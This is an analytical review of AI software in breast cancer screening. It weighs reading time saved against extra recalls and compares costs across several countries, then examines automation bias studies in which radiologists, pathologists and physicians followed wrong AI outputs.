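Half of the Norwegian reads took 25 seconds or less, and the average was 41 seconds. The quickest half therefore took up at most about 30% of the total reading time. If software removed exactly those reads, radiologists would still spend at least about 70% as much time reading as before.

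Hovda and colleagues reported only overall times, so their data don't show whether low-scoring mammograms are quicker to read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which reports the German PRAIM study, breaks reading times down by the software's label. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. The medians were 16 seconds for examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds for those without a label, and 99 seconds for those flagged as highly suspicious.

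Suppose the software clears 60 of a programme's 100 examinations. At the German averages, one radiologist would spend 2,340 seconds on those 60 and 2,680 seconds on the other 40. Clearing 60% of the examinations would therefore save 47% of the radiologist's reading time. If the software cleared 63.6%, as in Córdoba, the saving would be about 50%.

Replacing one of two readers on every examination would save about as much reading time, because it halves the slow reads as well as the quick ones. A double-reading programme could therefore match Córdoba's saving and still have a clinician look at every mammogram.

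The German radiologists could see the normal label, and their software could present those examinations one after another for faster reading, which may have sped them up. If so, the same examinations would take longer than 39 seconds in a programme without AI, and clearing them would save more than 47% of the time. A programme that already shows the label may have gained part of that saving before clearing any examinations.

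### Meetings, recalls and upkeep

Replacing a reader with software can create more disagreements for people to settle. Kelly and colleagues simulated this with British mammograms and found that ordinary reads fell by 46.4%, arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, and total reader time fell by 32.1%. Their totals imply that they counted one arbitration read as five ordinary ones, so the time saved depends heavily on how long arbitration takes.

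The saving also depends on how many people take part in each review. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of using AI on the mammograms of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. In their main scheme, the software replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. Staff also reviewed 1,345 examinations that the software would have recalled but the readers had not. The whole scheme saved 31% of reads with one person at each review, 25% with two and 19% with three. The extra reviews found 11 more cancers, and most took 30 seconds or less.

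Automatic normal reports should reduce this kind of work, because a cleared examination never reaches a meeting. Radiologists in PRAIM sent 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations labelled normal to consensus in the group that used AI, and recalled 1,905 of the women. At the Norwegian time allowances, clearing all of those examinations would have saved about 5,200 hours of reading, 1,700 hours of consensus and 1,900 hours of recall assessment. Two-fifths of the saving would have come from outside the reading room. (Twenty of the recalled women had cancer, so some of that time was not wasted.)

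A higher recall rate can cancel the saving. Under the Norwegian assumptions, replacing one reader saves one minute per examination and each recall takes an hour, so one extra recall per 60 examinations uses up all the time saved. Hovda and colleagues calculated the recall work at several rates, and subtracting any extra from the 3.3 person-years saved gives the following:

| Recall rate | Person-years spent on recalls | Net effect of replacing one reader |
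|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.9 | 5.6 saved |
| 3.2% (actual rate in 2024) | 6.2 | 3.3 saved |
| 3.6% | 7.1 | 2.4 saved |
| 4.5% | 8.8 | 0.7 saved |
| 5.5% | 10.8 | 1.3 lost |

Someone also has to install the software, check it on local images, audit its results and keep it running. Hovda and colleagues point out that this work often falls to radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff, who are already scarce. In Aberdeen, a coding error in an older IT system kept the images of 4,992 women, or 29% of those eligible, from reaching the AI system. The software also could not process about a tenth of the examinations it received, so the savings reported there apply only to the rest. Eight of the nine British services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed still used paper to tell readers what to do next.

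*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) puts the cost of IT, governance and staff oversight at £3.89 per examination, nearly twice the £2.02 licence fee.

### Reads against recalls in Córdoba

According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, the AI strategy in Córdoba avoided 39,834 reads and led to about 222 extra recalls, or roughly 180 reads avoided for each extra recall. The trial did not report this ratio, which is calculated from rounded published rates.

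A recall takes much more work than a read. A radiologist can read a mammogram in under a minute, at any hour and from another hospital. A recalled woman has to travel to a clinic, where staff may take more X-rays, perform an ultrasound scan or take a biopsy, and she may spend days worrying about the result. But a recall can also find a cancer, as about 30 of these 222 did on balance.

Converting both to the same unit makes the comparison more useful. The prices below come from Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, who put a read at €2.70 and a recall at €370.80:

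| Unit | Saved on 39,834 reads | Spent on 222 extra recalls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist hours, at 60 seconds per read | 664 | 222 | 442 |
| Radiologist hours, at 39 seconds per read | 432 | 222 | 210 |
| Euros, at Swedish prices | 107,600 | 82,300 | 25,300 |

The extra recalls use up between a third and a half of the radiologist time saved and about three-quarters of the money saved. At the Swedish licence price of €1.90 per examination, the software would cost another €59,500, making the AI strategy about €34,000 more expensive than double reading. This estimate leaves out any savings from treating cancers earlier.

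The trade-off between reads avoided and extra recalls was much worse for ordinary mammograms than for tomosynthesis. Based on the published percentages, the unit avoided about 21,500 reads of ordinary mammograms but made about 225 extra recalls, or one for every 96 reads avoided. At 39 seconds per read, radiologists would have saved almost no time after handling the extra recalls. With tomosynthesis, the unit avoided about 18,300 reads, which also take longer, and the recall rate hardly changed. Automation therefore saved the most work on tomosynthesis, but nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were also in tomosynthesis exams.

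### Who gains most from the saving

If software clears 6,000 of 10,000 examinations, a programme with double reading avoids 12,000 reads and one with single reading avoids 6,000. Programmes with double reading can also save a lot of work by using one reader instead of two for some examinations. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes how the Capital Region of Denmark moved about 70% of mammograms from two readers to one, which cut reading work by 33.5%. False positives also fell, from 2.39% of women to 1.63%, though the women screened before and after the change were different. The Swedish MASAI trial had 44% fewer reads with a similar approach. For programmes with double reading, the benefit of automatic normal reports is only the work they save beyond these reductions.

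With single reading, there is no second reader to remove. *TRUST* (2026), a preprint on clearing low-risk mammograms, estimates that its method would avoid 197 reads per 1,000 examinations, worth about 6,100 Canadian dollars in professional fees. The dollar figure does not subtract the cost of the software.

Fewer recalls may be the larger benefit in the United States, because radiologists there recall so many women. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, clearing examinations at a threshold of 0.05 would have avoided 41,127 reads and 2,444 unnecessary recalls. Even if each recall took a radiologist only half an hour, avoiding them would save about 1,200 hours, compared with fewer than 700 for the reads. But clearing these examinations would also have missed 30 additional cancers.

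Whether a service can use the saving depends on what it is short of. The United Kingdom has a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists, according to figures that Hill and Roadevin cite, and some breast services send mammograms elsewhere to be read because they can't keep up. Such a service would benefit from almost any fall in reads, and could accept some extra recalls if its clinics had room for them.

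Córdoba's AI strategy could lengthen waits in a service that already has a long queue for assessment appointments. If Córdoba's clinic had been full at 1,500 recalls, the strategy would have added about 220 women to the queue, and some women with cancer would have waited longer for a diagnosis. The time saved on reading would help only if the same radiologists could run more clinics, and if rooms, equipment and other staff were available. In Britain, radiographers do some of the reading, and Kelly and colleagues note that in some services they do not arbitrate. Freeing those radiographers would not shorten a queue for arbitration. A service short of assessment appointments should consider rule-out without AI support on the retained reads. This would probably reduce recalls, but the service would miss the extra cancers that AI support finds.

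### Is it cost-effective?

Economic models from three countries give different results, mainly because they assume different prices for a read and different benefits from finding more cancers.

Lyth and colleagues modelled 1,000 Swedish women who attend screening from age 40 to 74. In the model, two radiologists read the mammograms that the AI software Transpara scored 8 to 10, and one read the rest. This saved €20,703 on reading, but the software cost €20,840. The model still predicted that AI would reduce total costs by €59,320, through earlier diagnosis and cheaper treatment, and add 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health.

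That estimate of the benefit is probably too high. Lyth and colleagues assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer, which roughly halves the number of interval cancers. In MASAI, the number fell by only 12%, and the result was also compatible with no fall.

They also tested a version closer to automatic reporting, in which no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and only one read the rest. It saved the most on screening, €29,376, but the gain in health fell from 10.8 QALYs to 5.2. Some of that loss comes from removing the second reader from the higher-risk mammograms, so automating only the low-risk reads and keeping two readers for the rest might have done better.

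*An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2025) is more cautious because it first assumes that AI finds no more cancers than standard practice. At €3 per examination, AI was unlikely to be cost-effective, even when it replaced one reader on every mammogram. At €1, costs were about the same as without AI. If AI reduced interval cancers by at least 5%, it became cost-effective at €3 too. MASAI's results are compatible with such a reduction but do not establish it.

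Hill and Roadevin reached a much more favourable conclusion for the United Kingdom. In their model, replacing one reader with AI saved £31 per woman over her lifetime, and replacing both saved £160. The health gains were tiny, at 0.00019 and 0.00009 QALYs respectively, and the second could be a loss. Adding AI to two human readers cost £73 more per woman, or about £317,000 per QALY gained, far above their £20,000 limit.

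The British savings depend on a cost of £25.11 per read, which is more than ten times the Swedish figure after currency conversion. At the average radiologist's salary in the model, this would pay for at least 15 minutes of a radiologist's time, although a read takes about a minute. The figure includes some arbitration and temporary staff, but it still looks high. At a price closer to Sweden's, the software and its oversight would cost more than the read they replaced. The £160 saving also comes from software that reads every mammogram and decides whom to recall, so it does not apply to a programme that clears only the low-risk ones.

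## How far does a wrong AI output change a clinician's reading?

The estimates of time saved depend on radiologists reading the remaining mammograms as well as before. If they read with AI marks on the screen, a wrong or missing mark might change their decision. Ordinary screening records rarely show this effect, because nobody knows what the radiologist would have decided without the software. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to read the same cases with and without AI, and include many cases that the AI gets wrong.

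### Cancers that the software failed to mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) reports an experiment of this kind by Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial system that scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. It marked every region that scored 10 or higher. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

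The software had failed to mark the cancer in 14 of the 40 mammograms that showed it, and had wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal ones.

For the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. These misses are omission errors, and they fit the definition of automation bias because the readers did worse with AI than without it.

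On the 14 normal mammograms with false marks, readers' specificity rose from 21% alone to 39% with AI. A typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 alone and five or six with AI. This is more surprising, because following the marks would have led readers to recall more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' explanation that "human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions".

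Another possible explanation is that a low score beside a patch reassures a reader who was already worried about it. AuntMinnie reproduces one of the normal mammograms, on which the software had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read without AI, and only two did with it. If low scores did reassure them, the readers were following the software on the normal mammograms as well as the cancers, and doing so happened to make their readings of the normal ones more accurate.

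Readers may also have simply recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the software showed. Everyone read without AI first, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in six weeks. The comparison would have been cleaner if half the readers had started with AI. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which counts against a general change in how people read. If memory had any effect, it probably made the fall in sensitivity look smaller, since a reader who remembered a cancer from the first round would be likely to find it again.

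The drop is well supported (p = 0.002), but its exact size is uncertain because the group had only 14 cancers, so each one accounts for seven percentage points. Hall lists the limits the researchers acknowledge: few normal mammograms without marks, one company's software, and readers who knew mammography well but had little experience of AI.

### Where the readers looked

Readers paused their gaze slightly less often on the cancers that the software had missed, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without AI. On the normal mammograms with false marks, each fixation was slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues attribute them to the false marks.)

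These differences are small; the first amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second read. It seems unlikely that so small a change in searching could by itself make a reader miss half of these cancers. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer but dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The distinction matters for prevention, because failing to look at a cancer and dismissing it after looking require different remedies.

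Marks also slowed reading, from a median of 25 seconds for a mammogram with no marks to 34 seconds for one with four or more. Chen's group recommends that companies set their software to miss fewer cancers without showing more marks. That would take a better algorithm, because lowering the score at which a given algorithm shows a mark finds more cancers but also adds marks.

In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, AI also narrowed radiologists' search, but their performance improved. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), asked 12 radiologists to read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion instead of 4.4. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97.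 Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

The radiologists in this experiment used the software's marks to decide where to look. This works well when the marks are right, but the researchers in Nottingham had deliberately chosen many cases in which the marks were wrong. A narrower search is not a fault in itself, and Gommers and colleagues call it more efficient. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest radiographs, found that marks made readers spend longer on both the lesion and the whole image, so the effect on searching also varies with the type of examination.

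### The earlier experiment with false suggestions

Most discussions of automation bias in radiology start from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists each assigned a BI-RADS category to 50 mammograms while a screen showed one that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

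| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

Very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still misread more than half of the 12 mammograms for which the AI gave a wrong result, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

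For inexperienced readers, the 60-percentage-point gap is the difference in accuracy between readings with good advice and readings with bad advice. It can't be attributed to bad advice alone, because every reading came with a suggestion and the abstract describes no unaided reading for comparison. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of these mammograms correctly alone, bad advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and good advice raised it by 20. If they would have rated 75% correctly, bad advice lowered it by 55 points and good advice raised it by only five.

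In the first column of results, radiologists with very different amounts of experience scored almost the same when the suggestion was right, although one would expect the experts to do better on their own. The correct suggestions probably raised the inexperienced readers to the experts' level, so part of their 60-point gap is the loss of that help rather than harm from the wrong suggestions.

The measure is also stricter than a screening decision. A radiologist who chose "suspicious" when the right answer was "highly suggestive of malignancy" was counted as wrong, though the woman would need a biopsy either way. Dratsch and colleagues separately measured how far readers followed suggestions that were too high, which can lead to an unnecessary recall. On their scale, inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

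### Comparisons with an unaided reading

Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan used similar false suggestions but added the missing comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and then with AI and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its suggestion. The rounds were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

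On the altered cases, the radiologists showed automation bias 36.1% of the time when they had no heatmap, according to the research summary site Human-AI Coevolution. That fits about 130 of 360 readings. It is a large effect, though it also means that the radiologists resisted or ignored the wrong suggestion, or were wrong for another reason, in nearly two-thirds of the readings. The least experienced were again the most affected. (The next section discusses what heatmaps do.)

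Experience made an even clearer difference in an experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Some of the AI marks pointed to harmless variations, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks on the screen. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

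False marks therefore misled beginners in that experiment and did no visible harm to the experienced readers in Nottingham. Missing marks are harder to guard against. An expert can check a falsely marked spot and recognise a harmless pattern, but a missing mark gives the reader nothing to check. Even the experienced Nottingham readers missed almost half of the unmarked cancers they could have found.

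Skilled readers can lose more sensitivity than weaker ones when they use detection software, because they would have found more cancers on their own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises older research on computer-aided detection in mammography. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. An average over all readers could hide the loss among the best ones.

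Some of the effect may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Roy and colleagues summarise, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians wrong advice written by people, labelling some of it as AI advice and some as a human expert's. The clinicians' accuracy fell equally under both labels. The same kind of deference could already be causing misses in double-reading programmes where the second reader can see the first reader's decision.

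### Pathologists counting tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA to test. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the tumour percentage above or below 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

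The experts first made an estimate for each image without AI. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, with an AI estimate shown beside each. The AI was a real cell-detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. In both rounds, the experts had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% line without the AI followed a wrong AI figure to the other side. In another 29, a correct AI figure moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An AI system can slightly improve most estimates while making some of those near a treatment or testing cutoff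 worse.

The 7% may understate or overstate the effect of wrong AI advice. Its denominator includes estimates for which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, where bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, for example, at most 140 estimates were at risk, and the rate among them was at least 27%. But an expert who estimates 23% today might well say 27% in two weeks without any advice. Nobody in the study repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Rosbach and colleagues point out that 7% is close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard's earlier review found in other specialties.

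The study also measured anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a figure one has been shown. A simple model treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

Here w is the weight that the expert gives the AI, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (copies it). The fitted weight was 0.44, close to the 0.55 that the experts gave their own first estimate. If an expert correctly estimates that a sample is 20% tumour and the AI's estimate is 40%, a weight of 0.44 makes the expert's final answer about 29%, which is above the cutoff for testing. The laboratory then tests a sample that contains too little tumour, even though the expert did not fully accept the AI's figure.

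Giving the AI about half the weight is reasonable if it is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes. The problem is moving towards it when it is wrong. The experts gave poor advice less weight but did not disregard it. With a ten-second limit, the weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 spoiled estimates with the limit and 19 without it, but their average error was larger with the limit, at 28 points instead of 19. With so few cases, chance could explain that difference.

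### Physicians advised by a language model

Language models such as ChatGPT give a diagnosis in fluent sentences, often with reasons, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, tested the effect of wrong advice on physicians who were trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. A random half received advice that contained errors, and the rest received advice without errors. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial enrolled 50 participants, and the graders did not know which advice each had received.

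The physicians who received flawed advice diagnosed less accurately, so neither training nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected them. As with Dratsch's experiment, though, both groups had advice. The difference between them combines the damage from bad advice with the help that good advice gave the other group, and a third group without a model would have separated the two. The trial was also small, and working out a diagnosis from a case history is quite different from searching an image for a faint lesion. (The same researchers have since tested a remedy on 72 physicians.)

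A 2026 study did ask for an unaided answer first. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 answers from 46 physicians, each given before and after they saw a language model's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. On balance the advice helped a great deal, but how the physicians used it depended on whether they thought that a source cited with it supported the answer:

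| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, model was right: share who switched to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, model was wrong: share who kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model's advice had no supporting source, the physicians almost never gave up a correct answer, but they rejected good advice two times out of three. When it had one, they accepted most of the good advice but also gave up 65% of their correct answers when the model was wrong. They evidently overestimated how well a citation indicates that the model is right.

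### When clinicians trust AI too little

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists often give AI too little weight, and other research suggests the same. Their finding is the main challenge to the view that automation bias is the usual problem. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, lists "algorithmic aversion", the rejection of a machine's information, alongside automation bias.

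Under-reliance may be part of the reason that clinicians with AI did no better than the AI alone in some trials of language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial, on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found that AI helped, whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians with AI still did not clearly beat AI alone.

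Wrong AI figures spoiled 38 of the pathologists' estimates, yet Rosbach and colleagues describe the pathologists as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured over-reliance (trusting a wrong output) and aversion (distrusting a correct one) in physicians judging two AI systems. With the weaker system, over-reliance was 27.4% and aversion was 52.9%. With the other, over-reliance was 23.9% and aversion was 4.6%. Making a system more convincing can therefore remove most of the aversion but little of the over-reliance.

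The same reader can make both errors because the right amount of trust changes from case to case. Imagine a radiologist who sees a patch on a mammogram and thinks there is an even chance that it is cancer. The software has not marked it. How far should she lower her estimate? Suppose the software leaves 90% of harmless patches unmarked. If it fails to mark a share m of cancers, the chance of cancer in an unmarked patch is:

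m / (m + 0.9)

The answer depends on what kind of cancer the patch might be, as these invented figures show:

| Possible cancer | Share that the software marks | Chance of cancer if there is no mark |
|---|---|---|
| A solid mass | 99% | 1% |
| Faint calcium specks | 60% | 31% |
| All kinds together | 90% | 10% |

A radiologist who knows only the overall figure will lower her estimate to 10% every time. She will then trust the software too little when she sees a solid mass, and may recall a healthy woman, but trust it too much when she sees calcium specks, and may miss a cancer. Telling her to trust the software more would reduce the first mistake but increase the second, so she needs a better idea of which cancers the software misses.

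Under-reliance and over-reliance can also balance out in an average. A study that reports only overall accuracy with and without AI might find no change, even though readers ignored many correct marks and accepted many wrong ones.

### From the laboratory to daily screening

Laboratory experiments are good at showing cause because the same readers see the same images and the researchers know the correct answers. But the harm in daily work also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in an experiment the researchers choose that rate. The AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases in Nottingham and in 12 of the last 40 in Dratsch's experiment.

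*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Accuracy worsened with AI in 32 cases, and in 12 of these the pathologist had adopted the AI's wrong answer. Those 12 cases are 10% of the AI's errors but only 0.2% of all the diagnoses, so quoting just one of these percentages can make the system sound more dangerous or safer. The other 20 cases did not meet the trial's strict definition of harm from a wrong AI answer, which suggests that pathologists also change their minds for other reasons.

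The Nottingham result can be scaled in the same way. Suppose the software in a real programme fails to mark ten of every 100 cancers, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those ten. They would miss about three more cancers in every 100. With AI support, readers would still find more cancers overall if their sensitivity on the other 90 rose by four points or more. In the Nottingham set, the software failed to mark 35 of every 100 cancers. At that rate, readers would miss about 11 more, and their sensitivity on the other 65 would have to rise by about 17 points to break even. This is only a rough guide, because the 14 unmarked cancers may differ from those that a current system would miss in ordinary screening.

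It is hard to say whether the 32-point figure is too high or too low for daily work. Readers who see a wrong output in almost half of cases have many chances to become suspicious, so they might defer more to a more reliable system. Hall reports that Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, in the accompanying editorial, expects that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update. But a radiologist who has worked with a system for years may have learned which cancers it misses, which the Nottingham readers had no time to do.

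Cancer prevalence also matters, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the Nottingham experiment, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in screening. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, on what this means for rule-out. At a prevalence of 0.4%, clearing half of the examinations would raise prevalence among the retained reads only to 0.8%, so cancer would still be very rare. Wolfe wonders whether radiologists would behave as though it had become much more common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also raises the possibility that a higher proportion of cancers could shift radiologists' decisions without their noticing. An experiment in which most cases are cancers cannot settle how radiologists would behave when reading the retained examinations.

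American clinics widely adopted older computer-aided detection software before large studies had measured its effect. In a population-scale study cited by Roy and colleagues, Fenton and colleagues found that the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. The software made reading worse, but the result does not establish that automation bias was the reason, because both missed cancers and extra false alarms can lower that figure. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, blames how radiologists read alongside the software and how people evaluated and introduced it. He also notes that, a week after the Nottingham paper, *Radiology* published a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

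The recent screening trials give a better, though indirect, estimate for modern AI. In Córdoba, standard reading found 187 cancers, and readers with AI support missed 13 of them (7%) in the same examinations. Automation bias can account for at most that 7%, and the same readers found 54 extra cancers, far more than the 13 they missed.

But all those examinations had scores of 8 to 10. The Córdoba radiologists never read a low-scoring mammogram with its score on the screen, and a low score is the output most like the missing marks in Nottingham. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists read low-scoring mammograms, usually with one radiologist per examination, and interval cancers did not rise. That is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but extra cancers found because of high scores could have offset cancers missed because of low ones.

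The British EDITH trial could measure this more directly, because single readers in its sorting group see the "low likelihood" label and first readers in its second-reader group do not. The researchers could compare how many cancers these two sets of readers found in the mammograms that the software scored as low.

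## Why does automation bias occur, and what reduces it?

In the Nottingham experiment, readers using the software missed almost half of the unmarked cancers that they could find without it. Researchers who study pilots and other operators of automated systems have proposed several causes, and the right remedy depends on which matters most. If readers stop searching too early, they should search before they see any marks. If they notice a cancer but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it, they need to know more about what the software misses.

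### Searching less where the software marks nothing

The simplest explanation is that readers look less carefully at an image with no marks. Eye tracking gives this some support. Readers in Nottingham fixated slightly less often on unmarked cancers. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance while software marked bowel polyps for them.

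Radiologists in the study by Gommers and colleagues also searched less of the breast with AI. But AI made no significant difference to any of three kinds of miss: cancers they never looked at, cancers they looked at without recognising, and cancers they recognised and then dismissed.

Some errors clearly happen after the reader has finished searching the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents judged breast images shown with incorrect AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had placed in the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their plan for the patient to match the AI. They had already seen the finding and classified it correctly, so a narrower search cannot explain those mistakes.

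### Saving effort

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who did much of the early work on automation bias in flight simulators, thought that people accept a machine's answer mainly to save mental effort. Lyell and Coiera add in their 2017 review that some outputs are harder to check than others. Rosbach and colleagues point out that automation bias, which earlier researchers had mostly linked to doing several tasks at once, also appears when people have only one task. The difficulty of checking may therefore be a cause in itself.

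Checking a mark means judging one small patch, but checking that the software was right to mark nothing takes as long as reading the whole mammogram without AI. This difference could explain why missing marks did more damage than false ones in Nottingham.

### Believing that the machine is better

People may also defer because they think the software knows more than they do. Rosbach and colleagues cite research by Lee and Moray in which people relied on automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. They also collect estimates of how far people move from their first answer towards advice. People usually move about 30% of the way, but they moved about 45% when the advice came from an algorithm, and general practitioners moved 54% when they saw an AI system's estimate of a patient's cancer risk.

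Some of this deference is justified if the adviser is good. It also may not be specific to machines, since wrong advice in Gaube's experiment did as much harm when it was labeled as a human expert's as when it was labeled as an AI's.

Trust in AI can raise a reader's confidence even if the reader doesn't look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised their first readings after seeing AI output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category gave various reasons, including that they had overlooked a finding. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

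### Expecting a normal result

In screening, "normal" is the right answer more than 99% of the time. In a 2013 study that did not involve AI, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested how this affects radiologists by slipping mammograms with known cancers into a clinic's ordinary work. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms in a test where half the cases were cancers.

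A low score makes "normal" an even safer guess. In the invented programme, a reader who called every low-scoring mammogram normal without looking would be right 1,999 times in 2,000, and might work for months before making a mistake. The effect of a low score might add to the effect of rarity or largely overlap with it. We can't tell which from the reader experiments, because they included many cancers.

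### Time pressure and inexperience

Goddard and colleagues' review lists workload and inexperience among the likely causes. The evidence on time pressure conflicts. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it. In their own experiment, pathologists gave the AI more weight under a ten-second limit, but they did not abandon correct judgements for its advice more often.

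The type of advice may account for some of the conflict. The pathologists saw a single percentage, which is quick to read, whereas people in a hurry might skip advice that they have to interpret. A countdown is also a poor imitation of time pressure in a hospital, which comes from a long worklist and builds over a shift.

The evidence on experience is more consistent, at least for wrong suggestions. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), the pathologists' reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, so those with more than 15 years scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. In Pesapane's Milan experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions they saw before deciding, and the most experienced followed 30.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Each of those groups had only two readers.

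Experience helps less when the software flags nothing, as the Nottingham readers showed. In Povyakalo's research on older detection software, the best readers even lost the most sensitivity. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that both experts and novices are susceptible to automation bias.

### Why human and AI error rates cannot be multiplied

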